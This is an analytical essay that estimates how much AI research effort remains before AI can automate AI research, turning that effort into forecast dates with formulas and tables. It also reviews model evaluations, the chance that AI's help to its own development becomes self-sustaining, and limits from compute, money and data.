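METR's November tests included tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is more relevant because designing evaluations is AI research, and METR's staff do it professionally.

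In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models a broader set of tasks, drawn from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which have the highest scores on its capability index. A high index score evidently doesn't guarantee acceptable research work. However, the tasks came from studying AI trends, which is a different job from developing models.

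The test closest to a full research project had only two cases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. An agent that satisfied them half the time would still fail both cases a quarter of the time, so the experiment can't show how far AI is from that standard. It does show that an agent can complete a project's engineering without producing good enough research.

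OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labour, and say the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Those working on pretraining said they had developed some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff generally think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and writing.

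OpenAI nevertheless classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has publicly released at that level, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company uses this classification to decide on safeguards, but the rating doesn't mean the model can run research alone.

These results make a k well below 1 unlikely for the superhuman AI researcher. They can't distinguish a k of 1 from a k of 10, because they show only that AI falls short. They are fairly weak evidence even of that, since the samples are small and the graders usually knew that AI had done the work.

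### Why a steep trend doesn't fix the remaining effort

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. This is a problem for forecasters, who often treat a rising line on a chart as a measure of the distance covered. Nobody can say whether a five-point gain on a benchmark is the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top, whereas a one-degree rise in temperature is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. Fithian's results show the problem within a single measure, since one tenfold increase in task length was far easier for AI than the next.

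The tests also leave out part of the job. Suppose a research team spends 60 hours a week on work that a computer can check, which the tests cover, and 40 hours on choosing experiments and interpreting them, which the tests leave out. If AI improves from doing 10% of the checkable work to doing 95%, the team still has 43 hours of work, so its research can go only about 2.3 times as fast as without AI, even though a chart of the test scores looks almost complete. The tests don't cover 40 of those 43 hours, so fast progress on the chart doesn't show how long they will take to automate.

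The measured tasks are probably easier for AI than the unmeasured ones. Evaluators prefer tasks that a program can mark, and developers can also train their models most easily on those tasks. AI could therefore improve quickly at coding while its judgement improves slowly.

Judgement might still improve quickly once models are good enough at the other parts of research. One OpenAI pretraining researcher thinks he is better than the models at spotting which ideas deserve attention, but isn't at all sure this will last. METR's evaluation-design test can't yet show whether judgement is improving, because no tested model has scored above zero. That leaves no trend to extend, and a model one release away from a useful design would score the same as one decades away.

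## From remaining effort to a date

Most forecasters name a year rather than an amount of research. To turn an effort ratio into a year, they also need the rate at which cumulative effort grows. Suppose the total so far is E and it grows at a continuous rate g, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 40% a year g is 0.34, and if the total doubles every year g is 0.69. After t years the total is E × e^(gt), and AI crosses the threshold when the total reaches (1 + k)E. The wait is therefore

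t = ln(1 + k)/g.

At 40% annual growth, the wait is 2.1 years if k is 1 and 4.8 years if k is 4. Four times as much remaining effort takes only a little over twice as long, because the field does most of the extra work in the final years of the wait, when it is busiest.

If yearly effort stays at today's level, the wait is k/g instead, where g is the rate at which effort grew in the past. In the table, total effort has been doubling every three years.

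| k | Wait if effort keeps growing | Wait if yearly effort stays at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 13 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 43 years |
| 100 | 20 years | 430 years |

A forecaster who puts k at 10 when it is 100 will be wrong by about ten years if effort keeps growing, and by nearly four centuries if it stops growing. If effort instead doubles yearly for three years and then levels off, a k of 10 still takes about three and a half years, but a k of 100 takes 20 years, compared with less than seven if the doubling continued.

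Because of growth, a large difference in k can have little effect on the date, as Thomas Kwa's model for METR shows. His estimate of k for automating 90% of research tasks runs from about 4 to 48, depending on how quickly research gets harder. Yet assuming a rate near the top of his range delays his median date for 99% automation only to 2034.

### Help from AI before the threshold

AI already does some AI research, which shortens the time until it can do all of it. If AI does a share f of the tasks instantly and people must still do the rest, research can go at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 90% of the tasks, for example, makes research at most ten times as fast. Kwa's guess that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 implies a maximum speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times.

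Suppose k is 3 and human effort grows 40% a year. Without AI, the wait is 4.1 years. If AI makes each year of human effort worth s years, people need to supply only k/s of the past total, and the wait becomes

ln(1 + k/s)/g.

If AI automates half the tasks from now on, s is 2 and the wait falls to 2.7 years. The wait falls by less than half because AI's help comes early, before most of the human effort.

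That calculation assumes that research needs only labour. Researchers also need computers for experiments, and with the middle values in Kwa's model, doubling labour raises research output by only about 16%. With s at 1.16, the wait is 3.8 years, so automating half the tasks saves less than four months.

Kwa may have underestimated the effect of extra labour on research progress. The AI Futures Project calculates that METR's later estimates for Anthropic imply that AI speeds up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. At Kwa's middle values, AI would have to do about nine tenths of research tasks to produce that speed-up, far more than the 26% of work that Anthropic says its models lead. Alternatively, METR may attribute too much of the acceleration to AI.

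The speed-up will also grow. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the factor by which AI speeds up coding, minus 1 so that no help counts as zero, doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median guesses are a twofold speed-up in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a twentyfold speed-up for the automated coder. After subtracting 1, the increase is from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date around May 2028.

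Even large differences in estimates of the current speed-up change the date by only 20 months. The date is May 2029 if the speed-up in August was 1.2, near the top of a METR study's estimates, and September 2027 if it was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April. The doubling time is less certain than it looks, because the AI Futures Project bases it partly on Anthropic surveys that used different measures. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

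### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI's help could eventually replace growth in the other inputs to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with the number of researchers and the supply of computation held fixed. Whether this happens depends on the product of three quantities: the returns to research, how much AI's capabilities improve with better software, and how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable.

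Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research, r, at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, those 6.5 points raise it roughly 2.7-fold, which is just enough to produce the next 2.7-fold gain in the same time. If each point raises research effort by more than that, each gain comes faster than the last.

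Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The available evidence suggests that AI gave engineers almost no help at that time. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speed-up, which puts the actual figure at about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. The true figure over that period is probably lower, because people tend to overstate how much AI helps them and engineers' labour is only part of research effort.

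The finding that feedback falls short depends on r. If r were above about 1.8, a 9% gain would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put r at 2.1. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and recent points have probably added more than early ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

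*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the September 2026 paper by 22 authors, similarly concludes that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for this point, so it is not independent support. It also reports tentative extrapolations that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The extrapolations assume that METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024.

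The same paper names four sources of friction. Research gets harder as the easy results run out, experiments need computation and models need data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps simply take time. A large training run can last three months or more, and extra researchers can't finish it sooner. Better training methods could shorten such runs, though nobody knows by how much.

According to thezvi, METR's later study of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so the conclusion should carry less weight than one with published analysis.

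As long as companies keep hiring and buying chips, any help from AI shortens the wait before the threshold, even if that help isn't self-sustaining. If companies stopped adding staff and chips while feedback was below break-even, progress would slow, and a high k could mean a very long wait.

### What could slow the growth of effort

Computation may be the first input whose growth slows. In his post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects this to start within about three years, either because factories can't make enough chips or because investors balk at the cost. He saw signs of a memory chip shortage in early 2026. Slower growth in computation would limit experiments and also hold back some software improvements that deliver their full benefit only in larger training runs.

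Data centres also need land, electricity and the consent of people who live nearby. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. That is small compared with the industry's spending, but opposition could grow as the number of sites increases.

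Money sets a limit too. If Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, now close to $40 billion a year, kept growing about fourfold a year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in three years. Investors rather than customers fund most of the leading developers' spending, so growth depends on investors continuing to expect large returns. Revenue has grown about threefold a year for the industry and faster at Anthropic, but it would have to keep growing that fast at a much larger scale.

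The supply of text is another constraint. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the internet will not supply enough new data to sustain even the current rate of progress. Developers can make up some of the shortfall with data that AI generates and checks, which works well for mathematics and programming but may work less well for research judgement.

Developers can also slow down deliberately, and some paused training in 2026 over safety concerns. A pause leaves k unchanged and delays the date by at most the length of the pause, so a two-week pause hardly affects a forecast that runs for years. The delay is shorter if researchers keep working on other things. An agreement to hold effort at a fixed level would affect the forecast far more, because the right-hand column of the table above would then apply instead of the middle one.

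Most of the forecasts below leave out the possibility that governments or companies will intervene to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project has said since August that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Kwa's forecasts assume that nobody slows progress deliberately, and Greenblatt's mostly ignore aggressive government action. If governments or companies do intervene, the true dates will be later than forecast.

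### What the forecast dates imply

The conversion also works backwards. A forecaster whose median is t years away, and who expects cumulative effort to keep growing at rate g, is implicitly assuming that

k = e^(gt) − 1.

In March 2026, Greenblatt published a median forecast of early 2031 for research parity, about 4.8 years later. That implies a k of about 4 if effort grows 40% a year, and about 27 if it doubles every year. The 40% rate is the top of niplav's range for the whole field since 2012, and yearly doubling is the lower estimate for the growth of OpenAI's staff. The table applies both rates to several forecasts.

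| Forecaster and threshold | Forecast made | Median date | Implied k at 40% growth | Implied k if effort doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Lifland, automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | 3.1 | 17 |
| Cotra, research parity | By March 2026 | Early 2030 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Greenblatt, research parity | March 2026 | Early 2031 | 4 | 27 |
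| Kwa, 99% of research tasks | February 2026 | Late 2032 | 8.5 | About 100 |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | During 2027 | Below 0.5 | Below 1.2 |
| Surveyed AI academics, every task | 2023 | 2047 | Over 2,000 | Over 8 million |

None of these forecasters has stated a value of k. The figures are what their dates would imply if effort grew at a constant rate, which some of the forecasters explicitly don't expect. If hiring slows after 2029, as Kwa assumes, people would have done about 30 times all past staff-years of work by late 2032, rather than 100 times.

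The thresholds differ as well. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the source of the automated coder dates, defines that threshold as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Greenblatt's parity is the point where losing all its human researchers would hurt a company as much as going back to AI from around 2020. Going back to 2020 would hurt far more than going back one year, so parity arrives sooner than it would with a more recent baseline. Kwa gives two dates for 99% automation, late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in his discussion.

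The gap between two median dates is also a poor guide to the time between two thresholds. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that outdoes top experts in general are about three and a half years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the second threshold to follow only about 1.75 years later. The medians are further apart because each date has some chance of falling very late.

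The academics' date is the least informative about k. It comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites the survey's median as 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Both definitions cover far more than AI research. Respondents also gave very different answers depending on whether the question asked for a probability by a given year or a year for a given probability. Hardly anyone can believe that the remaining work is millions of times everything done so far, so these respondents may have expected effort to grow much more slowly. If it grew at 11% a year, the older estimate for the field, 2047 would imply a k of about 10.

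### Disagreements about distance and about growth

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model to forecast the same threshold, so their forecasts are useful to compare. In April, Kokotajlo estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 months, and Lifland estimated 4.5 months. That difference alone would make Lifland's date about three months later than Kokotajlo's, but it was two years later, so they disagreed mainly about how much more progress the automated coder requires, or about whether later doublings get easier.

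Naam objects that benchmark scores make AI look much closer to doing real research than it is. This objection is also about how much effort remains. If he is right, k is higher than the AI Futures Project's dates imply, no matter how fast companies hire.

Very late dates depend more on growth. In December 2025, Lifland gave a one in ten chance that the automated coder would arrive after 2085. If effort grew 40% a year until then, the field would have done over 400 million times as much research as it had by 2025. Some of that one in ten may reflect a belief that the problem is extremely hard, but most of it makes sense only if growth slows or stops. Greenblatt also gives slower growth in computation as a reason not to expect progress to keep speeding up, so his 2031 date probably implies a smaller k than the figures in the table, which assume constant growth.

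Experts have also disagreed about whether growth will accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 METR pilot study that asked how likely effective compute was to grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. Tripling the growth rate would cut the wait for any given k to a third.

### How the dates have moved

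The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both earlier and later. With median inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The model that replaced it in December 2025 gave dates for full coding automation that were three to five years later, mostly because the forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help early on, and to a lesser extent because of new evidence.

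In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which takes about a year off a wait of nearly four years. He had also lowered the 80%-success horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years of work to one, which saves about another six months at four months per doubling. So about two thirds of his change came from the shorter doubling time and one third from the lower required horizon.

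The August update made the dates slightly earlier. Three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue, gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs to all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but accept that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

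The largest recent change followed METR's study of Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that by 10 November they all expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. If effort doubles yearly, Kokotajlo's implied k fell from about 4 to at most 1.2 in three months. The research done in those months could explain only a small part of that fall. The forecasters had mainly changed their estimate of how much AI already speeds up its own development, which they now put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

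Greenblatt's dates moved less. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he extended the trend at the time and projected that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. In early 2026 he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. His median for parity predates METR's study.

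The November forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before. But that figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to attribute to AI. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi reads the same evidence less dramatically and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.
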